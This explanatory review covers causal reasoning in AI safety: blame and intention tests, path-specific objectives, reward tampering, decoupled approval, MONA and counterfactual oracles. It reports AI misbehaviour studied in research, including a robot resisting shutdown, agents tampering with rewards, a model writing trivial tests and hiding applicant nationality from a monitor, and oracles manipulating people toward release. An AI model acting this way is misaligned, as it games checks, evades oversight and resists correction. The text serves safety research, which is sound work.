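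Out of every 100 people, 20 would suffer an injury under the riskier action and 5 under the safer one. If all 5 are among the 20, the safer action would have spared the other 15, or 75 per cent of the 20. If none of the 5 are among the 20, it would have spared all 20 and injured 5 other people. The probability that the safer action would have prevented this injury is therefore between 0.75 and 1. It is 0.75 if we assume monotonicity, which here means that the riskier action never protects anyone, and 0.95 if we assume that the outcomes under the two actions are independent.

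Changing the two risks shows how far the judgements can diverge.

| Risk under the action taken | Risk under the alternative | Blameworthiness | Probability that the alternative would have prevented the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.015 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 20% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.16 to 0.21 |

If both risks were a tenth as large, the choice would be a tenth as blameworthy, but a victim would have just as strong a case that the choice caused the injury. An agent that raises a risk from 80 to 95 per cent is as blameworthy as one that raises it from 5 to 20 per cent, although most of the first agent's victims would have been injured anyway.

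A range may be enough to reach a verdict. Civil courts commonly decide on the balance of probabilities, which requires a probability above one half. When the riskier action more than doubles the risk, the whole range is above one half, so a court that accepts the data can find for the victim without knowing the exact figure. With risks of 20 and 15 per cent, the range includes values on both sides of one half, so the data don't settle the case.

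Further facts about the victim can help determine whether the safer action would have prevented the injury, as Dawid, Musio and Murtas explain in *The Probability of Causation* (2017). Suppose half the population has brittle bones and faces a 30 per cent risk of injury from the action taken and a 10 per cent risk from the safer one. For everyone else, the risks are 10 per cent and zero. The overall risks are still 20 and 5 per cent. If the victim's bones are normal, the safer action would certainly have prevented the injury. If they are brittle, the probability that it would have done so is between 0.67 and 1.

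Investigators may also be unsure what the agent did, for instance because part of its log is missing. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) recommends multiplying the probability of causation by the probability that the suspected cause was present, given the injury. If the probability that the cause was present is 0.8, a range of 0.75 to 1 for the probability of causation becomes 0.6 to 0.8.

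### Degrees of responsibility

The "but for" test gives odd results when several people contribute to an outcome. If Mr B wins an election 11–0, no voter could have changed the result alone, so no single vote passes the test. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) uses a version of actual causation that lets us change other facts before applying the test. If we must change at least k other facts before the outcome depends on a person's action, that person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1).

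In the 11–0 election, a voter's ballot becomes decisive only if five others switch, making the count 6–5, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If Mr B wins 6–5, each of his six supporters is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1. Their degrees of responsibility add up to 6, so they do not behave like probabilities, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out.

Responsibility in this sense is a level-three notion because it depends on how the same election would have gone if people had voted differently. It is easy to work out in an election, where everyone knows the votes and the counting rule. For a patient who died after taking a drug, the prescription's responsibility is 0 if the drug was inert and 1 if it was the save-or-kill drug, and no trial can distinguish the two drugs.

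Even with full knowledge, how responsible someone is can depend on which hypothetical changes we allow. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Her responsibility for the broken bottle is 1 if we may imagine that she did not throw and Billy's rock still did not hit it. But Billy never misses, so we might reject that scenario as unreasonable. We would then have to imagine that he did not throw either, and her responsibility would be only 1/2.

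Chockler and Halpern also define a "degree of blame", which is the responsibility an agent should expect to bear, given its beliefs before acting. For example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullet is fully responsible for the death, and the other nine are not responsible at all. But if each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be loaded, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

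This kind of blame is still level three, even though people can assess it in advance. A doctor who prescribes the inert drug, knowing how it works, has a degree of blame of 0 for a death. For the save-or-kill drug, the degree of blame is 1/2, because the drug would kill half the patients, who would have lived without it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness is 0 for both drugs, so a designer who asks for an agent that "minimises blame" has to say which definition they mean.

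Someone can kill intentionally and still have zero blameworthiness. In a case based on one by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Jones intended the death and caused it. But if we judge him by probabilities that make Black's success certain, his blameworthiness is zero, because Smith would have died whatever Jones chose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result but reply that nobody could be certain of Black's success. If Black were very likely to succeed, though, Jones's blameworthiness would still be almost zero, which is a good reason to consider intention as well.

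### Testing what an agent intended

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test whether an agent intended an outcome by asking, roughly, whether it would still have chosen its action if the action had made no difference to that outcome. We fix the outcome at the value the action would give it, and check whether some alternative would then be at least as good for the agent. If so, the agent intended the outcome. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is about to have lunch with Sibella. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends Rufus's death. He would still plant it if Sibella were going to die anyway, so he does not intend her death.

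If Louis wanted both of them dead, guaranteeing one death might not stop him. The definition therefore uses a minimal set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were guaranteed.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adopt the same idea but correct a flaw in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition identifies which result an agent intends. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos to maximise the time a person spends watching. Sometimes the person falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its best score but is beyond its control. The earlier definition selects the best possible result, so it implies that the algorithm intends the person to "watch" only while asleep. Under the corrected definition, the algorithm intends the person to watch only when its recommendation affects how long they watch.

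Both definitions combine the outcome of one action with the other consequences of a different action in the same circumstances, which makes them level three in form. But they apply to the agent's own model of the world, whether or not that model is true. Applying them means finding out what the agent would do if it believed the outcome was guaranteed. An investigator can try to produce that belief and observe the agent's choice. This experiment on the agent requires no guess about what would have happened to anyone else.

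Such experiments are unusually informative for software agents. An investigator who has saved an agent's exact state and random seed can restore both, change one belief, and see what this agent would have done on this occasion, which is impossible with a person like Louis.

Ward and colleagues define a behavioural version of intention, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this matches the definition based on beliefs and goals if the agent responds optimally to every such guarantee and departs from the alternative policy only when doing so gives it strictly higher utility.

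They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game where the player should collect a coin. Earlier researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was placed in front of it instead, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, which suggests it intended to get the coin.

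Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. This change is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help. In another test, the researchers instructed it to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead.

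In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this would mean that the model had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence changed more than the one belief it was meant to change. These tests are individual demonstrations with a model from 2023, and they are better evidence of how the method works than of what language models intend.

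The behavioural test is also very broad. A thermostat stops heating a room that something else is keeping warm, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. More seriously for safety, both definitions exclude harm that an agent foresees but does not want. Under these definitions, someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money does not intend to kill the passengers. The law has a separate notion of indirect intent for such cases. Blameworthiness also covers them, since the bomb raises the passengers' probability of death from almost zero to almost one.

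The definitions do cover harm that an agent causes as a means to an end. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee. Under the definitions, it intends to stay on. An agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility, which is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive.

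### Blame among several agents

Blame becomes harder to assign when many agents act together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen whose combined catch destroys a fishery. Each reasonably expects the others to overfish, so his restraint would hardly change the risk, and his blameworthiness is therefore low. As a group, they could have saved the fishery, so their blameworthiness is close to 1.

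*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies how to divide such blame fairly. A team's total blame is the gap between its expected score and the best expected score it could achieve. This is a level-two quantity because it compares average results under different policies. Under the simplest method, each agent's blame is the amount the team would gain if that agent alone improved. Suppose two agents earn a point only if both press a button, and neither does. Neither could have earned the point alone, so neither gets any blame. If one press were enough, each would get blame for the whole point.

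The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents might improve. In both versions of the button example, it gives each agent half the blame. But Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it can increase an agent's blame when the agent adopts a better policy, which would be a bad incentive if anyone used blame to train agents. They propose a method that avoids this fault but leaves some of the blame unassigned.

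Explaining why a particular failure happened requires level three. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that standard definitions of actual causation can go wrong when agents react to one another. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If we hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed, a leading definition counts the bodyguard's action as a cause of death, much as the officer's decision counted as harming the drowning soldier. This is a mistake, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink didn't contain the antidote.

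Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions that would have to change for the outcome to change. An action in that set counts as part of the cause only if the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it. This leaves only the assassin's action as the cause of the victim's death.

They compared the definitions on a card game between two teams of two, in which each team bids cards for prizes. In 250 games that one team had failed to win, they looked for changes to that team's play that would have won the game. One 0–0 draw with five cards per player had 19 combinations of causes and accompanying changes. When the team made 12 moves, the leading definition misclassified at least two of them in half the games, judged by the new definition. Correcting such errors changed the two players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50 to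 112 per cent, depending on the formula for dividing responsibility. People who agree on what happened can therefore assign responsibility very differently if they use different definitions.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies a clinician and an AI system treating simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round the AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician accepts or overrides it. For one run in which treatment failed, the paper estimates an 82 per cent chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation.

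About 54 per cent of that effect would have come directly through the patient's condition, and the rest through the later actions of the clinician and the AI. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest leaving the AI's later responses out of the clinician's share of the blame, because a clinician may be unable to predict how an unfamiliar AI will respond. The clinician's share would then be 73.5 per cent for that decision. The researchers also examined 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed runs. The part of the effect that came through the clinician's later choices shrank as the simulated clinician's trust in the AI increased, and fell to zero with complete trust.

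All these percentages depend on a monotonicity assumption about noise. Any process of this kind can satisfy the assumption without changing its observable probabilities, so no data on patients and treatments could refute it. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest reporting ranges instead of single percentages.

### Who has to make these judgements

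Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect an autonomous agent to focus on judgements it can make before acting, especially blameworthiness. An agent choosing between a 20 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of harm can judge blameworthiness without knowing whether the same people would be hurt either way. It also does not need to work out its own intentions, because investigators can test those from outside.

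A designer could, though, train the agent with fines from an auditor. After each injury, the auditor would fine the agent in proportion to the probability that the safer action would have prevented it. Setting the fine requires level-three (counterfactual) reasoning, but the fine itself is an actual event, so the agent can learn to predict it like any other consequence of its actions.

If the auditor always uses the lowest figure the data allow, the fine is 0.75 for each injury. Injuries follow 20 per cent of the agent's risky actions, so the average fine per risky action is 0.15, which equals its blameworthiness when costs are equal. The same holds for any pair of risks, because the lowest figure multiplied by the risk of injury is the difference between the two risks. Using a higher figure does change the agent's incentives, but the change depends on an assumption about which people would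 have been hurt either way.

An agent needs level three, counterfactual reasoning, if people ask it to explain an accident, because it is then doing the auditor's job. For example, they might ask the sepsis AI whether an override at step 10 would have saved the patient. To give a single figure such as 82 per cent, it would need an assumption that no patient data could test.

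## Removing an agent's incentive to act through a chosen part of the world

An auditor can fine an agent for injuries because people broadly agree on what an injury is. Setting a fine for changing somebody's tastes or political opinions is much harder. A system that earns a point whenever a user clicks on an article can raise its score by finding articles its users like, or by making their tastes easier to predict. To penalise the second method directly, the designer would have to specify which changes of taste are bad. The designer can instead give the agent a goal under which changing people's tastes doesn't raise its score.

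### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) analyses such systems with causal influence diagrams, in which some nodes stand for the agent's decisions, some for the rewards it maximises, and the rest for other variables. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Every other arrow shows a direct causal influence. In the diagram for a recommender, the choice of post affects clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing their opinions.

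An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if influencing X is a means of getting reward. To define this exactly, let a* be an optimal action and let a be another action. R(a*, X(a)) is the reward the agent would get in a given case if it took a* but X took the value it would have had under a. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, changing X in this way would change the average reward.

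Suppose users click on an angry political post 60 per cent of the time, partly because the post makes them angrier. If they saw the same post but kept the opinions they would have had after seeing a recipe, they would click 40 per cent of the time. The two figures differ, so the recommender has an incentive to influence opinions. This definition of an incentive is at level three because it combines one post with the opinions the same user would have had after a different post.

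The test for the incentive is much simpler. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the action to X and on to the reward. Without such a chain, the incentive cannot exist, whatever the probabilities, but a chain shows only that some set of probabilities would create the incentive, and the real ones may not. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier version of the theory, in which the test was only whether an agent would gain by controlling a variable. That test would include users' opinions from before they saw any posts, which no post can change.

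The test depends on having the right diagram. Designers often know which arrows to draw because they built the system and chose its reward, but leaving out an arrow from posts to opinions assumes that posts don't directly affect people's opinions, which may be false. The test also can't measure how strong an incentive is.

### Taking delicate things out of the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A reward may be hard to write because people cannot agree on a ranking, as with political views, or because the law forbids it, as with rewarding a trading system for moving a market price. A reward may also be impossible to enforce. If an agent can rewrite its own reward function, the new function may no longer penalize the rewrite.

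Their solution is a path-specific objective. Let Z be the delicate state and a₀ the default action. The agent chooses the action a that maximises the average of R(a, Z(a₀)), the reward when Z is held at the value it would have had under a₀ and everything else responds normally to a. Because a cannot affect Z(a₀), the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z. It may still change Z as a side effect, which the objective neither rewards nor penalises.

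In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can take a long path or a short one, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can push the person into the river to get past.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Go the long way | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Go the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
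| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, earning 10. If the designer had thought to subtract 11 points for barging, this behaviour would score −1. The path-specific agent doesn't need this penalty. It plans as if the person stays on the path whatever it does, so barging gains it nothing and it goes the long way for a reward of 1.

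The agent still responds to changes it did not seek. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested a version that took a random action a tenth of the time. When it accidentally knocked the person into the river, it went on to use the short path. That kind of response may be acceptable in some cases, but here most people would want the agent to help the person out first.

### Drift without an incentive

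Their second test uses a recommender simulation devised by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever they are shown. Neural networks learn to predict clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst, which favours networks whose users have become more predictable.

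The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since there is nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They changed the score used to choose which networks to copy, so that it no longer depended on the preferences the networks had helped to create. Over 100 runs, preferences drifted more slowly, while accuracy barely fell and loyalty changed at its usual rate. The change added less than 15 per cent to training time. An earlier remedy, moving the networks between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end.

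Removing the incentive did not stop the simulated users' preferences from drifting. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the users always came to like what they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add a third condition, that a delicate state must also be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. But if the articles that a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them, an agent that tries only to interest the user will still do that harm. Nobody has a general way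 to prove that a state is stable, although a single counterexample can show that it is not.

The path-specific agent is unsafe in the simulation because its objective leaves out side effects on preferences, which can be predicted with level-two causal reasoning. Even perfect knowledge of every counterfactual would not make the agent safe, so this limitation is unrelated to levels of causal reasoning.

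### Why experiments cannot settle the objective

A designer can calculate the path-specific objective from experiments if the agent acts once, the delicate state and everything else respond to the action separately, and the noise behind the delicate state is independent of the noise behind everything else. With more than one step, this is usually impossible because the state of the world after the first action, S, affects both the later reward and the later delicate state, Z. Calculating the objective requires S as it would be under a to work out the reward, and S as it would be under a₀ to work out Z. No experiment can observe both in the same case. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect when one variable has to take two values in this way. Such a variable is called a recanting witness.

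For example, suppose S is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either action. Z copies S, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. They match in any experiment, so both actions always earn 1.

Under the path-specific objective, action a scores 1 only when the S it produces matches the Z that the default action would have produced. Its average score is therefore the probability that S would be the same under both actions, which no experiment can measure.

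| | Score of a | Score of the default action |
|---|---|---|
| S would be the same under both actions | 1 | 1 |
| S would always differ between the actions | 0 | 1 |
| Z drawn afresh, 0 or 1 with equal chance | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This can change what the agent does. Suppose action a also brings a bonus of 0.2. The agent should take a if S would be the same under both actions, because 1.2 is more than 1, but refuse it if S would always differ, because 0.2 is less than 1. Yet a actually earns 1.2 in both cases, and it is hard to see how refusing it makes the agent safer.

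The definition of the incentive has the same problem. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over Z if S would always differ, but not if S would be the same. The graphical test doesn't require the designer to know which is true. If the diagram has an arrow from the action to S, a chain of arrows leads through Z to the reward, and the designer knows to cut it. The designer may sometimes try to remove an incentive that did not exist, but that is usually a smaller mistake than leaving one in place.

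### Three substitutes that need only predictions

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways of choosing a value for Z when Z(a₀) is out of reach.

| Substitute | Value of Z used in the score | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | Its present value | Z can be recorded and changes little |
| Forecast | A draw from a rule for how Z usually changes | The designer knows how Z tends to develop |
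| Simulated default policy | A draw from a simulation in which a trusted policy acts | The designer can simulate the whole system |

Suppose a user now clicks on 30 per cent of the football articles they see. With a fixed state, the designer scores next month's recommendations as if the figure were still 30 per cent. With a forecast, the designer might use 25 per cent because the season is ending. With a simulated default policy, the designer might simulate a month of random recommendations and use the resulting figure.

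In each case the designer scores an action a by its expected reward when Z is set to the chosen value z, or E[R | do(a), do(Z = z)]. This is a level-two quantity, because it involves two interventions but doesn't depend on what Z would have been in the same case under another action. Each substitute also removes the incentive completely. The designer's rule sets z regardless of the agent's action, so no chain of arrows leads from the action through Z to the reward. This holds only if the rule uses nothing that the action affects. If the forecast used next week's clicks, for example, the agent could influence the forecast and the incentive would return.

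The designer loses some accuracy in the score. In the example of S and Z, a fresh draw of Z matches S only half the time, so the default action scores 0.5 although it always earns 1. If a third action brought a guaranteed reward of 0.7, the agent would choose it and earn 0.3 less than the default action would have brought. But it would still have no reason to influence Z. The untestable part of the objective therefore affects the agent's performance, but the safety property needs only level two.

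With a good enough simulator, the designer can also calculate the exact objective. The designer runs the simulator once with the default action and records Z, then runs it again with action a, using the same random numbers and holding Z at its recorded value. The result is exact for the simulator but may not be exact for the world it simulates.

All the substitutes share the same practical difficulties. Nobody can set a real user's tastes by hand, so the designer needs a model of how clicks depend on tastes, and tastes are hard to observe. Someone also has to decide which parts of the world are delicate, and that is partly a moral question.

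### Splitting an action into parts

Another approach replaces the question with one that an experiment can answer. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) develops this approach from an example inspired by Pearl's work. Smoking causes heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. To find the effect of smoking by other routes, we would need to know how many people would have heart attacks if they smoked but had the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers, and no trial can produce that combination in one person.

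But suppose nicotine affects the heart only through blood pressure, and the other substances in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. Then the impossible combination is what happens to people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes. Statisticians call the effects of the nicotine and of the other substances separable effects. Before nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers can predict the result of smoking them from an ordinary trial of giving up smoking, provided that nothing else influences both blood pressure and heart attacks. Once the cigarettes exist, a trial can test the prediction.

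Being able to run that later trial matters because the assumptions behind the original calculation can fail undetected. Robins and colleagues describe a drug for river blindness that sometimes damages sight. A trial randomly assigns people to the drug or a placebo and gives them access to a clinic that treats the damage. People outside the trial choose whether to take the drug and have no clinic. The researchers want to know how the outsiders would have fared if they had made the same choices with access to the clinic.

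People who are keen on medicine are more likely to take the drug outside the trial, and would also be more likely to use the clinic. This link makes the usual calculation wrong. No experiment that varies only trial membership and the drug can detect it, because inside the trial nobody chooses whether to take the drug, and outside it nobody has the clinic. Opening a clinic for people outside the trial would test for the link directly.

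Splitting the action does not always help. If a third factor responds to both nicotine and the other substances, and affects both blood pressure and the heart, we can no longer predict the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes from the ordinary trial. A new trial could still measure that effect, but *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) points out that it would no longer isolate the route through blood pressure. Splitting the action also cannot separate two routes that begin with the same arrow, as in the example of S and Z, where the action affects only S.

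A designer can split an AI system's action if the action affects the delicate state and the rest of the world through separate channels, and if the designer can set the input to each channel separately. Suppose a recommender chooses both an article and its headline, and only headlines change people's opinions. The designer could then take the headlines from a default policy and let the recommender choose the articles. The designer can't split the action this way if the article itself both earns the click and changes the reader's mind.

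The treatment may not need to be literally split. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) lets researchers use two different treatments in place of the parts, but they need further assumptions to explain how the original treatment works. Early work on separable effects dealt with treatments given once, which is a problem for agents that act repeatedly. *Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) extends the theory to treatments that continue over time.

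### Tampering with the reward

Several older proposals for safe agents are special cases of path-specific objectives. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This is the fixed-state substitute, because the model stays frozen and changing the real user's opinions no longer affects the score. It works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. If the training data include the effects of earlier posts on opinions, the recommender will be rewarded for those effects too. One remedy is to train the model on posts offered one at a time.

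In other proposals, the delicate state is the reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that should collect diamonds but whose reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past its user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

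One solution is for the agent to judge its plans by its present reward function, which again holds a state fixed. If the agent still foresees that a corrected function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks, because a chain of arrows leads from its first action through the future reward function and its later actions to the reward. If it plans as though its later actions will also follow the present function, that chain disappears. It then neither avoids the user nor tampers, and it collects diamonds once the user has corrected it. The designer therefore has to hold the delicate state fixed throughout the plan as well as in the final score.

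A second solution uses a counterfactual reward function, the one the agent would have had if it had followed a safe policy. In the example, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that its reward function under that policy would reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

If the agent uses only what it knew before acting, this proposal requires only level-two reasoning, because the agent is predicting the result of a policy. This is true even though *Reward Tampering Problems* draws the proposal as a twin network, which suggests level three. The agent needs level three only if it also infers, from how this user reacted to what it actually did, how the same user would have reacted to the safe policy. At either level, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy,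 and it may seek information about the user's wishes in unwelcome ways, such as by interrogating the user.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to protect an agent's feedback from tampering. A supervisor scores each action by how good its long-term consequences are likely to be, and the agent maximises only its next score. Normally the agent receives the score for an action after performing it, when the action may already have corrupted the score. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

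In ordinary training, the agent is scored on the action it performs. In decoupled approval, it is scored on a separately chosen action that it asks about. Suppose the performed action adds 100 points to whatever score comes back. The extra points go to the action the agent asked about, so on average they favour no action over another. Uesato and colleagues prove that the agent's expected learning step is then the same as it would be with uncorrupted scores. Decoupled approval therefore needs no estimate of what the score would have been without the tampering.

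The method was tested in a three-dimensional game where agents collect apples. The feedback passes through movable blocks, so an agent can raise its apparent score by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the performed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

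Most of the improvement came from using approval and maximising only the next score. Agents trained this way did not seek out chances to tamper, but they took the ones they came across on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. A rival method, which trained a detector to penalise tampering, failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 84 per cent of episodes by the end.

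The scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment is weak evidence about the mistakes human supervisors would make. The proof also assumes that tampering changes every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this is often unrealistic, because some actions may specifically raise their own scores. For example, a post might persuade the supervisor that such posts are valuable. Decoupling would not fully protect against this, because the supervisor's changed opinion would affect their answers to later questions about such posts.

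### Cutting every route through the future

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the graphical test to language models. It addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and especially multi-step hacks. As in approval training, the agent maximises only the reward for its next action, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful that action will be later. The diagram then has no chain of arrows from an action through later states to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over anything beyond the present step. Ordinary training gives an agent such an incentive over every later state and reward.

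In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were better. In another experiment, the model reviewed loan applications. With ordinary training, it learned to hide an applicant's nationality in its notes, where a monitor would not notice it, and then use it in the final decision. MONA prevented this too.

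The method only requires the overseer to predict whether an action will be useful, which is level two. The designer doesn't have to say which parts of the future are delicate, or work out what they would have been under a default action. But the agent can learn only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee, so it may miss good ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players at first thought was a blunder.

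The agent also keeps an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action, for instance by telling people what they want to hear. The overseer must not base approval on how the action turned out, because then a chain of arrows would again lead from the action through the future to the reward, and in the experiments the multi-step hacks could return.

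## Oracles that answer as if nobody will read the answer

An overseer can approve an action before seeing its results. It is harder to train a forecaster this way, because the obvious test of a forecast is whether it comes true, and by then people may have acted on it. The system's answer can then affect its reward by influencing the people who read it.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* gives the example of an AI that predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If investors trust the prediction, the company may quickly go bankrupt, which makes the prediction correct and earns the AI full reward. An AI has an incentive to make such self-fulfilling predictions when its reward depends on what happens after its answer is published. A system trained only on old share prices has no such incentive, because its predictions can't change those prices.

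Armstrong and O'Rourke also worry about manipulation. They assume a worst case in which an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, after which it could get the highest possible reward. Shutting the oracle down before anyone saw its answer would remove its incentive to manipulate people, but also any incentive to give a useful answer.

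### Scoring only the hidden answers

Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

1. People ask the oracle for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and it gives an answer, o.
2. A random device decides whether an erasure event, E, takes place.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
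4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward for accuracy has to be a proper scoring rule, a formula S(F, o) whose expected value is highest when the oracle's answer, o, equals the expected value of the quantity it is predicting, F. A common one is −(F − o)². Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 10 or 20. An answer of 15 is wrong by 5 either way and scores −25. An answer of 20 is either right or wrong by 10, so it scores −50 on average.

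The oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

Here P(E) is the probability of an erasure. It multiplies the score of every answer equally, so it has no effect on which answer is best. When an erasure happens nobody reads o, so o cannot influence F. Since S is a proper scoring rule, the best answer is

o = E(F | E)

This is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer designed to get the oracle released would earn nothing if people read it, and would probably score poorly if they didn't.

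### Why this is a level-two question

The formula E(F | E) describes an association, which is level one. But because erasures happen at random, like treatment in a randomised trial, it equals E(F | do(E)), the expected value if somebody hides the answer. The two could differ if operators chose when to hide answers. If they hid answers more often during market panics, for example, E(F | E) would underestimate share prices in general.

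A level-three question would be whether a company that collapsed after a bad forecast would have survived if nobody had read the forecast. Neither the oracle nor its designer has to answer that.

The twin network in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* clearly shows that the oracle gains nothing by influencing the real world, because its reward depends only on an imagined world where nobody reads its answer. A twin network can also represent how the two worlds are related, such as how many of the companies that fail after a bad forecast would have failed anyway. But the oracle's reward doesn't depend on this relation, so the relation never affects its best answer, and the twin network adds nothing here beyond level two except a clearer picture of the design.

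*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* represents the same oracle with two ordinary diagrams. In one, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. In the other, nobody reads it, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both the ability and an incentive to influence the world.

### Forecasting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle for 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies' profits range from 0 to 25. With one, a company's profit is 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, this rule gives:

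| Published forecast | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

During training, the network's error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the others. Even a perfectly trained oracle would forecast a profit of 6 for this company, which would then earn 7.8. For the most profitable company, it would forecast 25, and the profit would be 32.5.

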